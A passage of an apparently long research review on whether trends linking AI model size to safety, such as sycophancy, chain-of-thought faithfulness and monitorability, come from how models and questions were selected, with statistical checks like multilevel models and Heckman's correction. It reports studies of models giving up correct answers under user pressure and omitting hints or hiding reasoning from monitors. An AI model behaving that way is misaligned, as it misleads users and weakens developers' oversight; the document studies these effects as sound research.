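The test describes the user in a short biography and checks whether the model gives the answer that such a person would prefer. Very small models may seem independent because they cannot infer that preference from the biography, just as small models in MASK seem honest because they have no belief to contradict. To check this, researchers could ask each model directly which answer the user would prefer, and compare models only on the questions where all of them identify it correctly.

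When users state their view openly, small models no longer have this advantage, and the trend can reverse. *Check My Work?* (2025) had a simulated student suggest an answer to a question. A wrong suggestion cut the accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano, one of the smallest models tested, by 15 points, and a right one raised it by 14.7. The effects were generally much smaller for the full-sized models. Part of the difference is a ceiling effect. GPT-4.1 already answered 84% of questions correctly without a suggestion, so a right one could add at most 16 points, compared with 32 for GPT-4.1-nano, which started at 68%.

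Studies of models that process images also disagree. *How Scaling VLMs Trades Cognitive Biases* (2025) found that total sycophancy rose with size in most of the models it tested. *SycoPhantasy* (2026), which had small open models score fantasy characters, found that sycophancy fell with size, with a correlation of −0.963 between sycophancy and the logarithm of size. The reported p-value implies that this correlation is based on only six models.

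A single small model can strongly influence the results from such samples. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) measured how often 12 open models gave up their own answer for a wrong one that seven other participants had agreed on. Llama-3.2-3B did so in 40.8% of trials, and no other model exceeded 16.9%. Any correlation with size in this sample would depend heavily on whether Llama-3.2-3B was included.

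Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, estimates how much extra training it takes to reduce sycophancy to a fixed level. For Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the estimate grows in proportion to N^0.89, where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger would need about 7.8 times as much corrective training. Under the rule Canale set in advance, the data were inconclusive on whether the required training grows more slowly than model size. For false answers, the exponent was −0.05, so larger models needed about as much correction as small ones.

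### Questions that a model first answered correctly

Many sycophancy tests ask a question, push back on the answer and see whether the model changes it. A change is an improvement if the first answer was wrong. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore distinguishes unsupported yielding, which is abandoning a correct answer when the user objects without giving new information, from rational updating, which is correcting a wrong answer in response to evidence.

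A sycophancy score that combines corrections with capitulations can fall with scale simply because accuracy rises. Suppose every model gives up 10% of its right answers when a user suggests a wrong one, and corrects 70% of its wrong answers when the user suggests the right one. A small model with 40% accuracy will switch to the user's answer on 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 70% = 46% of questions, and a larger one with 90% accuracy on only 16%. The larger model will look far less sycophantic, even though both give up right answers equally often. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) avoids the problem by reporting the two kinds of change separately.

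Counting only questions that the model first answered correctly removes this effect, but it creates the same problem as conditioning on beliefs in MASK. A model with 40% accuracy is probably pressured mostly on easy questions, while one with 90% accuracy is also pressured on hard ones.

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, measured how much this matters. They tested five models on 462 questions about images and scored each model only on the questions it had first answered correctly, which left between 214 and 308 questions per model. They repeated the comparison on 126 questions that all five had answered correctly. The table shows how often each model gave in to the user in its written reasoning during a single exchange, for the three models with averages available on both sets.

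| Model | On its own correct questions | On the common questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-4 | 61.4% | 54.6% |
| Grok-4.2-Reasoning | 37.1% | 17.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 17.9% | 6.0% |

The ranking of the five models did not change, but their sycophancy rates fell by very different amounts. Mistral-Small-4 had the lowest initial accuracy, so the common questions were closest to its original set, and its rate fell least. Its gap with Grok-4.2-Reasoning widened from 24 to 37 points. The separate question sets had made the weakest model look less sycophantic relative to the others than it was.

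Besides difficulty, the mix of questions may be a reason. Half of the shared questions came from a test of racial stereotypes, compared with about 30% of the questions on which Grok and Mistral were originally scored. Using the same questions for every model makes the comparison fair, but their mix can differ from that of the full benchmark.

Some studies of the causes of sycophancy need examples of it, which can exclude the least sycophantic models. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) kept questions that a model answered correctly even after the options were swapped, then looked for cases where pressure changed the answer. Simple pushback changed Gemma-2-9B's answer on only 0.8% of questions. That left 12 examples, too few to analyse, so the study reports no pushback results for that model. Because this selects on the outcome, conclusions about how models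 give in to pushback come only from models that do so more often.

### Answers that a model is unsure of

Two models can answer the same questions correctly with very different degrees of certainty. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured certainty by asking ten leading models for a verdict on each of 240 moral scenarios 21 times. They then replayed conversations with and without a line in which the user stated the opposite opinion. The line changed verdicts about 40 percentage points more often where a model's verdicts were fairly evenly split than where they all agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 points on its ten most evenly split scenarios and 25.5 points overall.

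A model's average therefore depends on the share of its answers that are uncertain. Suppose a small model and a large one each change 5% of their certain answers and 45% of their uncertain ones under pressure. If 40% of the small model's answers are uncertain and only 10% of the large model's are, the small model will change 21% of its answers overall and the large model 9%. Sycophancy will appear to fall with scale, although the models respond identically to pressure at each level of certainty.

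*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) deals with this by counting only questions on which a model is completely certain. On one set of medical questions, Qwen2.5 32B gave in to pushback 52.3% of the time overall, 48.9% when it was certain and 67.2% when it was not, so uncertainty explains little of its overall rate. But models of different sizes would again be certain about different questions, so comparing them would require questions on which all the models are both correct and certain.

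The kind of pressure also matters. Huang and Zhang ranked models when users stated an opposing opinion and again when users merely challenged the answer, and found the two rankings almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of −0.01. A trend with model size under one kind of pressure may therefore be absent under the other, even with the same models and questions.

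## Whether larger models give less faithful reasoning

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Developers read it to look for deception and other misbehaviour, which they could miss if the reasoning is unfaithful. Researchers can't observe a model's true reasoning directly, so they rely on indirect tests, and the effect of model size depends on the test.

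### The V-shaped result of 2023

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models the same questions with and without written reasoning. If the answer was the same both times, the model probably didn't need the reasoning and may have written it to justify a conclusion it would have reached anyway. The researchers therefore treated a high share of unchanged answers as a sign of unfaithfulness. This is only a proxy, because the written reasoning may accurately describe how the model reached its answer even if the model could have answered without writing it.

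Lanham and colleagues tested a series of Anthropic chat models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. On six of eight multiple-choice tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer most often, so the share of unchanged answers fell and then rose with model size. They suggested that smaller models could not make use of written reasoning, while larger ones could often answer without it.

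They then tested the models on addition problems, where the share of unchanged answers rose steadily with size. They left out the two smallest models, which did not reliably reply with a whole number, so they could have missed the falling part of a V-shaped trend. For weak models, the proxy's result also depends on the type of question. A model that cannot add will probably give two different wrong numbers and look faithful, but on a multiple-choice test it may pick the same letter twice and look unfaithful.

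### Small models that favour one letter

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the multiple-choice experiment on three families of open models: Llama 2, FLAN-T5 (with the related FLAN-UL2) and Pythia DPO, a version of Pythia trained on human preferences. They could not test the original models, because Anthropic had not made the series available.

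The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, gave the same answer with and without reasoning about 99% of the time, although its accuracy was no better than chance. It was choosing the same letter almost regardless of the question. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues also asked each question without reasoning after shuffling the answer options, and calculated

normalised unfaithfulness = U / N

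where U is the share of answers that stay the same when the model writes out its reasoning, and N is the share of questions on which it picks the same letter after the shuffle. A model that always picks A scores 1 / 1 = 1. One that guesses at random among four options scores 0.25 / 0.25 = 1. One that knows every answer scores 1 / 0.25 = 4, because the right answer keeps its letter only a quarter of the time. The correction therefore lowers the scores of small models relative to capable ones, and the V in the Pythia results becomes much shallower.

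Even without the correction, the right side of the V-shaped Pythia curve depends on the order of the options. The table shows the published shares of unchanged answers, averaged over the eight tasks.

| Model | Original order of options | Shuffled options |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia DPO 70M | 98% | 99% |
| Pythia DPO 160M | 82% | 99% |
| Pythia DPO 410M | 88% | 85% |
| Pythia DPO 1B | 24% | 36% |
| Pythia DPO 1.4B | 29% | 32% |
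| Pythia DPO 2.8B | 30% | 29% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59% | 58% |
| Llama 2 13B | 60% | 60% |
| Llama 2 70B | 65% | 65% |

From 1 billion parameters upwards, the Pythia average rises in one column and falls in the other. When the options were shuffled, all six Pythia models scored close to chance on every task, so neither side of the V is much evidence about models that can reason. The Llama 2 trend is similar in both columns and remained after normalisation.

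Normalised unfaithfulness correlated strongly with accuracy, with an R² of 0.74 (the share of variance that a straight line explains), compared with 0.025 before normalisation. To see why, suppose a model knows a share k of the answers to four-option questions, with or without reasoning, and guesses randomly on the rest. Its answers with and without reasoning will match on k + (1 − k) / 4 of the questions, which is also its accuracy. N is 0.25, so its normalised unfaithfulness is four times its accuracy, regardless of the content of its written reasoning. Bentham and colleagues therefore doubt that the measure captures faithfulness.

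The Llama 2 results suggest that it captures whether a model needs to write out its reasoning. Between 7 and 70 billion parameters, the share of unchanged answers rose on five tasks and fell on three: algebra problems, MMLU and TruthfulQA. With the options in their original order, those were also the only three tasks on which reasoning made the 70B model more accurate. (When the options were shuffled, TruthfulQA no longer fitted the pattern.)

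There is little evidence that reasoning becomes less faithful as capable models get larger. Bentham and colleagues count only Llama 2 and the 20-billion-parameter FLAN-UL2 as beating chance on all eight benchmarks, and the three sizes of Llama 2 are too few to show where a decline begins. FLAN-T5 alone showed no clear trend, but its published results on one set of easy science questions are identical to two decimal places for the models with 77 million, 2.85 billion and 11.3 billion parameters, which suggests an error in the data.

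### Tasks that require written steps

If large models look unfaithful because they can answer without reasoning, the trend should change on tasks they cannot do in one step. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, gave models such a task. Four boxes contain the letters A to D, and the model must track the letters through a series of swaps, writing down the arrangement after each one. Without written steps, every capable model tested, up to 14 billion parameters, did no better than chance on problems with four or more swaps.

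Xin then replaced one arrangement in a partly written solution with a wrong one and let the model continue. If the model relies on what is written, its answer should follow from the wrong arrangement. The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the edit 16% to 18% of the time, while those with 14 billion followed it 97% to 100% of the time. The rate also rose with size in Gemma 3 and Llama 3. Across 25 models, it correlated at 0.99 with how accurately the models tracked the boxes before the edit.

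But accuracy may again be responsible for much of the trend, because a model counts as following the edit only if it carries out all the remaining swaps correctly. The smallest Qwen3 base model returned to the true arrangement in only 4% of cases, and in 77% it produced a wrong sequence that didn't follow from the edit either. Of the replies that either followed the edit or returned to the true arrangement, about 80% followed it, compared with nearly all for the 14B model. This comparison may make small models look more faithful than they are, because a weak model that ignored the edit would often fail to work out the true arrangement too, and such replies are left out.

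As a check, Xin counted only problems where the model had been correct up to the edit. The rate still rose with size among the 12 capable models, with a rank correlation of 0.80. This controls for mistakes made before the edit but not after it. The results are good evidence that large models rely on written steps when they need them, and weaker evidence that small models rely on them less.

Larger models seem to settle on an answer sooner on easy questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations while it was still reasoning. They tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and four smaller models trained to imitate it. On MMLU questions, the probes predicted the answer earlier for larger models, often well before the text revealed it.

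This size comparison excludes the harder GPQA-Diamond benchmark because the smaller models collapsed onto particular answer choices. On that benchmark, as the full-sized DeepSeek-R1 reasoned, the accuracy of the probe and that of a reader of the text rose at almost the same rate, with a difference in slope of 0.012, compared with 0.417 on MMLU. The trend towards less revealing reasoning therefore comes only from MMLU, the easier benchmark. The trend is also uneven, since the 7B, 14B and 32B models gave similar results. The 671B model also differs from the others in training as well as size.

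### Whether models mention a hint

A model can depend on its written reasoning and still leave out something that influenced its answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested for such omissions by adding hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, another model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Across 12 open reasoning models, the acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

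Young found almost no relation (R² = 0.07) between this rate and the logarithm of a model's active parameters, the ones it uses for each token. The analysis covers 11 models because the developer of the twelfth has not disclosed its size. With so few models, the corresponding correlation of 0.27 has a 95% interval from about −0.39 to 0.75, so a fairly strong positive trend remains possible.

The trend depends heavily on how size is measured. Several of the models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token (the active parameters). GPT-OSS-120B, for example, uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion. In Young's published results, total parameters give an R² of 0.55, with larger models acknowledging hints more often. Accuracy on the questions without hints gives an R² of 0.47. Active parameters cover a narrower range than total parameters, from 3 to 37 billion instead of 7 to 685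 billion, but by the range restriction formula this would lower an R² of 0.55 only to about 0.27.

Neither measure isolates the effect of size, because the 11 models come from eight families. Only the OLMo 3 family offers a clear comparison of sizes, but its two models come from different releases, and which one scores higher depends on the scoring method. Young's main judge gave the 7B model 56.9% and the 32B model 81.0%, while a second procedure gave them 80.2% and 71.9%.

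Young scored each model only on cases where a hint changed its answer, so the set of cases differed between models, as it does in some sycophancy tests. Hints changed between 20.2% and 44.6% of answers, depending on the model. Models acknowledged hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key 79.4% of the time, but hints about their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. A model swayed mainly by unauthorised-access hints will therefore look more faithful overall.

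Young's result doesn't contradict Lanham and colleagues' 2023 result, because the two tests measure different properties. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) distinguish causal faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. Lanham and colleagues' proxy concerns causal faithfulness, which means that the answer depends on the written reasoning. Hint tests concern explanatory faithfulness, which means that the explanation reflects how the model made its decision.

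### Explanations and monitorability

Larger models mostly give more faithful explanations in tests. Siegel and colleagues inserted random words into questions and checked whether models' explanations were more likely to mention words that changed the answer than words that did not. They tested 75 models from 13 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and also applied one of their measures to proprietary models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini. Within each family, faithfulness rose with size on every measure.

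Part of this rise could come from differences in which words change strong and weak models' answers. A strong model probably changes its answer mainly when the new word alters the meaning of the question, and an explanation would naturally mention such a word. A weak model may also react to irrelevant words, which are harder to work into an explanation. Siegel and colleagues note that they used ordinary common-sense tasks, where an accurate model's faithful explanation is usually plausible too. The trend may not hold when a model has an incentive to conceal how it reached its answer.

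*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) measures how much a model's explanation helps another model predict the first model's answers to similar questions. The score is the improvement in prediction accuracy divided by the largest possible improvement, so a rise from 80% to 85% counts as 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25. The score rose with each increase in size across six Qwen 3 models and tended to rise with size in Gemma 3, but it showed no clear trend among proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

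Mayne and colleagues found a similar pattern for seriously misleading explanations, which led all five predictor models to the wrong prediction. The rate fell from 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 7.4% for Qwen 3 32B. But it differed little between GPT-5 nano (8.4%) and the much stronger GPT-5.2 (7.7%), and it was lower for Gemini 3 Flash (5.8%) than for Gemini 3 Pro (7.8%). They suggest that very weak models explain themselves badly and that size stops mattering above a modest level of capability. If so, a study would find a clear trend only if it included very small models.

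Some of these tests also require skill. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to explain a prediction by editing the input so that the prediction would change. Larger models succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. A small model could fail because it edits text badly, even if it can partly identify what drove its prediction.

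For safety, the more practical question is monitorability, or whether someone who reads the reasoning can detect what is driving the model's behaviour. Xin cites MonitorBench, a 2026 benchmark on which more capable models tended to be less monitorable. Monitorability on the benchmark was higher when the deciding factors shaped the intermediate reasoning instead of only the final answer. This fits the results on the box task and on hard questions. It also suggests that monitoring a given task could become less reliable as models learn to do it without writing out the steps. In Xin's experiment, accuracy without written steps on problems with only two swaps was 9% for the smallest chat version of Qwen3 and 58% for the largest.

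Training can change monitorability without any change in model size. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tracked monitorability during reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. It was often highest when the training data included instruction-following tasks, but training on one subject did not reliably improve it in that subject. Differences in training data could therefore be mistaken for an effect of scale, as could differences in chat training.

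## How to test whether a trend comes from selection

Researchers can run most checks for selection on data they already have. The table lists seven checks, ordered roughly from least to most effort, and only the last needs new questions.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flow chart of models and questions dropped | A stage that removes many cases, or mostly cases of one kind | Models that outsiders don't know exist |
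| Varying the threshold | A trend that depends on one arbitrary cutoff | Bias under every cutoff |
| Leaving out one family at a time | A trend that comes from one developer's models | The same bias in every family |
| Slopes within families and multilevel models | Differences between developers that look like an effect of size | Selection of sizes within a family |
| Common item set | Differences that arise because models answered different questions | Trends on questions outside the set |
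| Item response model | Differences in the difficulty of the tests that each model took | Scores that are missing because they were bad |
| Fresh questions | The effects of a filter and of luck | Flaws that old and new questions share |

### Counting what was left out

A flow chart shows the number of models, questions and answers before and after each exclusion, along with the rule used. Zhu started with 548 model configurations and ended with 96, keeping benchmarks with scores for at least 60 models and configurations with scores on at least 8 of 13 benchmarks. Zhu also reports that requiring results on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that includes images, would have left at most 66 configurations.

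A correlation also depends on which models are missing. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to forecast events in simulated cities, strategy games and epidemics. Only 17 of the models had a score on ForecastBench, which uses real events, and the missing seven included six of the eight most capable. The correlation between scores on the simulated benchmark and general capability was 0.86 for all 24 models and 0.79 for the 17. The 17 have 81% of the full sample's spread in capability. According to the range restriction formula, this narrower spread alone would lower the correlation to 0.81, which accounts for most of the drop.

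### Varying the threshold

A result that holds only at one cutoff for including models may come from selection. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts models tested on different benchmarks on one capability scale. It normally includes only models with results on at least four benchmarks. Relaxing this rule left most capability estimates similar but produced more outliers.

One of Zhu's conclusions does change with the rule. Zhu predicted that adjusting for release date would lower the main capability factor's share of common variance by at least 15 percentage points. The share fell by 14.9 points when each reasoning setting counted as a separate model, by 24.1 when each base model counted once, and by 16.5 among 58 configurations with known training compute. The prediction failed under the first rule and succeeded under the other two. But the 95% interval for the 14.9-point drop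 runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the three results may not really differ. Researchers should compare estimates and their intervals across rules, not just whether the prediction succeeds under each.

Rules for excluding answers need the same check. In one version of a simulated-city test, a handful of absurd replies raised the average error from 0.065 to 216. Lee and colleagues then reasonably excluded implausible answers, but they wrote the rule after seeing the replies, so readers need both figures.

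### Leaving out one family at a time

*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 14 models, a larger share of the larger models' errors were severe. The correlation stayed statistically significant when the researchers removed each model in turn. It was weakest when they removed the largest model, with a p-value of 0.026. The trend therefore doesn't depend on any single model, but it could still depend on a model family, because removing one model leaves the rest of its family in the sample. At least three of the 14 are Gemma 3 models.

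*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tests a method for predicting a model's benchmark score from a tenth of the questions. It leaves a whole model family out of the data used to fit the method, then checks whether the method works on that family. The Qwen family had 58 or 59 models, while the other four had about 20 each, so removing Qwen would probably change a trend pooled across such a sample the most. Researchers studying evaluation awareness had already left Qwen out, so the equivalent check there is to add it back.

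### Slopes within families and multilevel models

Fitting a separate line to each family prevents differences between developers from creating a trend. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) did this for the error rate of safety probes. Each doubling of model size multiplied the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5, 0.79 in Gemma 4, 0.86 in Qwen2.5, 0.89 in OLMo 3 and 0.93 in Ministral 3. A tenfold increase in size would therefore cut the error by about 60% in Qwen3.5 and 21% in Ministral 3. Error fell with size in all five families, but at rates too different for a single slope to describe well.

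Pooling can also make a slope too steep. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the slope within three Llama families averaged 0.17 units of capability per unit of the natural logarithm of training compute. Across all models with known compute, it was 0.22. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better training methods, so the pooled slope probably includes some of the benefit of better methods.

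Families often have too few models for reliable separate lines. A multilevel model combines them:

y_ij = β₀ + u_j + β₁x_ij + e_ij

Here y_ij is the safety score of model i in family j, x_ij is the logarithm of its size, β₁ is the shared slope, u_j is the family's distance from the overall average, and e_ij is the remaining scatter. The analyst assumes that the u_j come from one normal distribution, which pulls the estimates for families with few models towards the average.

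Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. They fitted a multilevel model to the results of 45 open models and concluded that size and release date were the main influences on safety. They excluded families with only one model. A slope within a family can't be estimated from one model, but the exclusion means that the conclusion may not apply to developers that release only one.

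The formula assumes the same slope in every family, which the probe results contradict. Analysts can let the slope vary by family, but they need more families to estimate how much it varies. β₁ can also still mix differences within families with differences between them. Analysts can fix this by entering each family's average size and each model's distance from that average as separate variables. For the three imaginary families in the earlier Simpson's paradox example, this method would give a slope of −5 within families and +5 between them.

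Multilevel models can also measure the effect of researchers' own choices. In *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods for predicting when an event such as death will happen. They ran each method on 49 datasets, tuned it in three ways, and included the tuning criterion as a variable in a multilevel model. The choice of criterion substantially changed the calibration of the more complex methods. Calibration scores also improved artificially as the share of cases with unknown event times rose. Researchers studying scaling could add their inclusion rule as a variable in the same way.

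*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the unknown sizes of closed models with their size rank within each series, starting from 0 for the smallest. This keeps closed models in the analysis but treats a doubling of size the same as a twentyfold increase. Among its 15 models, family explained nearly all the variation in how robust moral judgements were during role-play, and size had no effect. For susceptibility to the assigned role, family explained 54% of the variance, which was not statistically significant. Sorting 15 models into six groups at random would explain 36% of the variance on average, so even a large effect of family is hard to establish in a sample this small.

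### The same questions and the same models

A common item set contains only the questions on which every compared model gives a usable answer. Using one fixes a problem in some sycophancy studies and the MASK reanalysis, which score each model on different questions.

The set of questions that every model answers usably shrinks as researchers add models. If each model gives a usable answer to 90% of the questions and the failures are independent, ten models leave 35% of the questions and twenty leave 12%. In practice, models often fail on the same questions, so more remain. The weakest model has the most influence over which questions remain, and these tend to be easy. Researchers can repeat the analysis without the weakest model to see how much the trend depends on its influence over the question set.

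The same idea works for comparing benchmarks if the comparison includes only models with scores on both. Lee and colleagues found that their simulated benchmark correlated at 0.90 with FutureEval, a leaderboard for forecasting real events, but at only 0.37 with ForecastBench. FutureEval and ForecastBench covered different sets of models, which could have caused the gap. On the 14 models with scores on both, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.46, a difference of 0.38 with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.79. The different model sets may therefore explain about a quarter of the original gap, but the check does not show what causes the rest.

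Sha and Zhao used a fixed set of tasks to test a trend over time. They measured the effective dimensionality of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Effective dimensionality is roughly the number of independent ways in which AI agents' results differ. As newer agents solved more tasks, it appeared to fall, with a trend statistic of −0.56 on a scale from −1 (a steady fall) to +1 (a steady rise).

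A task that nearly every agent solves gives little information about how agents differ. If a share p of agents solve it, the variance of the results is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half succeed and 0.09 when 90% do. So Sha and Zhao repeated the analysis on the 70 tasks whose variance changed by less than 20% between early and late agents. The trend statistic was 0.05, so the apparent fall came at least partly from tasks becoming too easy.

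These 70 tasks are only 14% of the benchmark, and their difficulty can change even when their variance is stable. If 25% of early agents and 75% of late ones solve a task, its variance is the same in both groups. The check does not always remove a trend, however. When Sha and Zhao gave every benchmark on the Open LLM Leaderboard equal variance, a fall in dimensionality among stronger models became clearer, and the statistic went from −0.42 to −0.72.

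### Item response models

When few models have taken the same tests, a common set may be too small to use. Item response models, which come from educational testing, estimate the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026), the probability that system j answers item i correctly is

P = σ(aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ))

where θⱼ is the system's ability, bᵢ is the item's difficulty, aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong systems from weak ones, and σ converts the result into a probability.

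Suppose a weak model with ability 0 takes only an easy test of difficulty −2, and a stronger model with ability 1 takes only a hard test of difficulty 1. If the discrimination parameter a is 1, they score 88% and 50%, so the weak model ranks first on a simple average. If other models took both tests, we can use their results to estimate the difference in difficulty, and the item response model can then rank the two correctly.

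This requires enough overlap in the items that different systems were scored on. The paper's experiments had at least two items per system and three systems per item. Estimates can still be biased if whether a score is missing depends on what it would have been, such as when developers publish only good safety results.

*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) tested several estimation methods on tables with different patterns of missing answers. mirt, a standard software package, failed to produce estimates for complex patterns. The paper lists safety refusals, along with slow connections and usage limits, as causes of answers that are missing completely at random. That assumption would be wrong for most safety studies, because refusals depend on the question and the model's training.

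*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies a similar formula to whole benchmarks. Its table covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks but contains only 1,324 scores, about 19% of the possible total. The researchers estimated that the capability of leading models grew by 0.55 units a year. To see how much this depends on the choice of benchmarks, they repeated the estimate 100 times, dropping some benchmarks at random each time. The median was 0.54, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. So the trend does not depend on a few benchmarks, but this test cannot reveal a bias that most of them share.

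A deliberate split is a better test for a suspected bias. For example, the paper compares benchmarks that developers report with those they don't. This method may work less well for safety results than for capability results, because it assumes that all the tests measure one underlying quality, and safety benchmarks often rank the same models differently.

### Fresh questions and weighting

The most direct way to test whether a filter created a trend is to write new questions in the same way, leave them unfiltered, and run all the models on them. If the trend disappears, the filter or chance probably created it. The new questions may still share a flaw with the old ones, especially if the people writing them have learned what confuses models.

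New expert questions are expensive, but simulators can generate questions with little computation. In one of Lee and colleagues' city simulations, computing the probabilities of events over the next ten years takes less than two minutes on one processor core. The researchers also split their simulated worlds into random halves and ranked the models on each half. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.94, so they do not depend on a few unusual worlds.

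If researchers know how they selected the questions, they can also correct for the selection with inverse probability weighting, which gives each question a weight of 1 divided by its chance of selection. If a study includes 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, each easy question gets a weight of about 1.1 and each hard one about 3.3.

Lee and colleagues did something similar for 750 questions about a strategy game. They had chosen equal numbers of questions from five ranges of probability, although most candidate questions had probabilities near 0 or 1. The effect of such a selection rule can depend on the measure. Weighting barely changed the correlation between capability and forecasting score, from 0.18 to 0.19, but it lowered the correlation between capability and discrimination, a measure of how closely forecasts follow the true probabilities, from 0.72 to 0.47.

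Weighting models is harder, because nobody knows the chance that a developer would release a given model. Weighting also cannot represent a kind of model that has no chance of inclusion. If researchers estimate that chance from size alone, weighting will not correct for developers holding back the less safe models of each size.

### Heckman's correction

The economist James Heckman developed a two-step correction for this last problem in the 1970s. In labor economics, researchers can observe wages only for people who have jobs, and people who would earn little are less likely to take one. The same steps apply here to safety scores that researchers can observe only for some models.

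The selection equation estimates each model's chance of inclusion from its size x and another variable z:

P(included) = Φ(w), with w = γ₀ + γ₁x + γ₂z

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns w into a probability. The second step adds a correction term to the equation for the safety score y:

y = β₀ + β₁x + cλ(w) + e, with λ(w) = φ(w) / Φ(w)

where φ is the height of the normal curve at w. The term λ(w) is large for models that were unlikely to be included. Such a model probably got in because of something the researcher cannot observe, and c measures how strongly those unobserved influences are related to safety. If c is zero, selection has not biased the slope.

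Suppose small models have a true average safety score of 50 and a 16% chance of being included in the sample, while large models average 60 and have an 84% chance. Then λ is 1.53 for small models and 0.29 for large ones. If c is 5 points, the models in the sample will average 57.6 and 61.4, so a true difference of 10 points looks like less than 4. Including λ in the second equation recovers the full difference if the assumptions hold.

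The correction needs a variable z that affects inclusion but does not directly affect the outcome. Wage studies often use the number of young children, on the assumption that it affects whether a parent works but not the wage an employer offers. Without such a variable, w depends only on size, and λ is almost a straight line in w. Their correlation is about −0.99 for inclusion chances between 16% and 84%. The regression can then barely separate the effect of size from the effect of selection, and the result depends on the assumption that unobserved influences follow a normal distribution.

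Samples of AI models rarely include a variable that affects which models are tested but is otherwise unrelated to their safety. Price affects which models a team can test, but it is also related to size. A licence may prevent outside testing, but developers who avoid scrutiny may also train their models differently. Release date determines whether a model was available in time, and newer models have newer safety training. A server failure during the week of testing would be more suitable, though it would probably exclude too few models.

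A team could create a suitable variable by randomly choosing which released models to test. This would correct only for the team's own selection, not for developers' decisions about what to release. To correct for those decisions, researchers would also need the sizes of the unreleased models, and outsiders often don't even know how many there are.

### Bounds

Researchers can instead calculate how far the missing scores could change the result. Suppose four models have log sizes of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The smallest model's score m is missing, and the others score 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. The slope of the line through all four is

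slope = (−1.5m − 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.55 + 1.5 × 0.60) / 5 = 0.185 − 0.3m

| Missing score | Slope per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.185 |
| 0.25 | +0.110 |
| 0.50 | +0.035 |
| 0.617 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.115 |

The slope therefore lies between +0.185 and −0.115, and it stays positive unless the missing score exceeds about 0.617. The smallest model would have to score higher than any of the others to reverse the trend. This is unlikely on many tests, but the smallest models scored best on TruthfulQA, so a researcher would need a reason to rule that out here.

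The calculation needs no assumption about why the score is missing, but the bounds widen quickly as more scores go missing. If the second-smallest model's score were missing too, the slope could lie anywhere from −0.165 to +0.235. The bounds also don't include the uncertainty in the observed scores.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, take a similar approach to private variants. They calculate how many variants a developer could have tested before its lead over a rival stopped being good evidence of a better model. That number depends on how similar the variants are, because choosing the best of several near-identical models raises the score only slightly. In their illustration, if every pair of variants has scores with a correlation of at least 0.56, the lead remains good evidence with as many as 17 variants, but not with 27.

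On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 of 394 leads between neighbouring models lacked statistical support even before accounting for hidden variants, so ordinary uncertainty was already the larger problem for most of these comparisons. Accounting for three hidden variants removed the support for one of the other three leads.

The similarity of a family's variants is hard to determine even with full access to the family. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small Qwen2.5 model and tested them on two benchmarks. The typical correlation between versions was about 0.90 when the researchers pooled all the questions, but 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores. A leaderboard would rank models by that average, and most of the uncertainty in it came from the smaller benchmark, on which the versions were less alike.

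### Which models the trend describes

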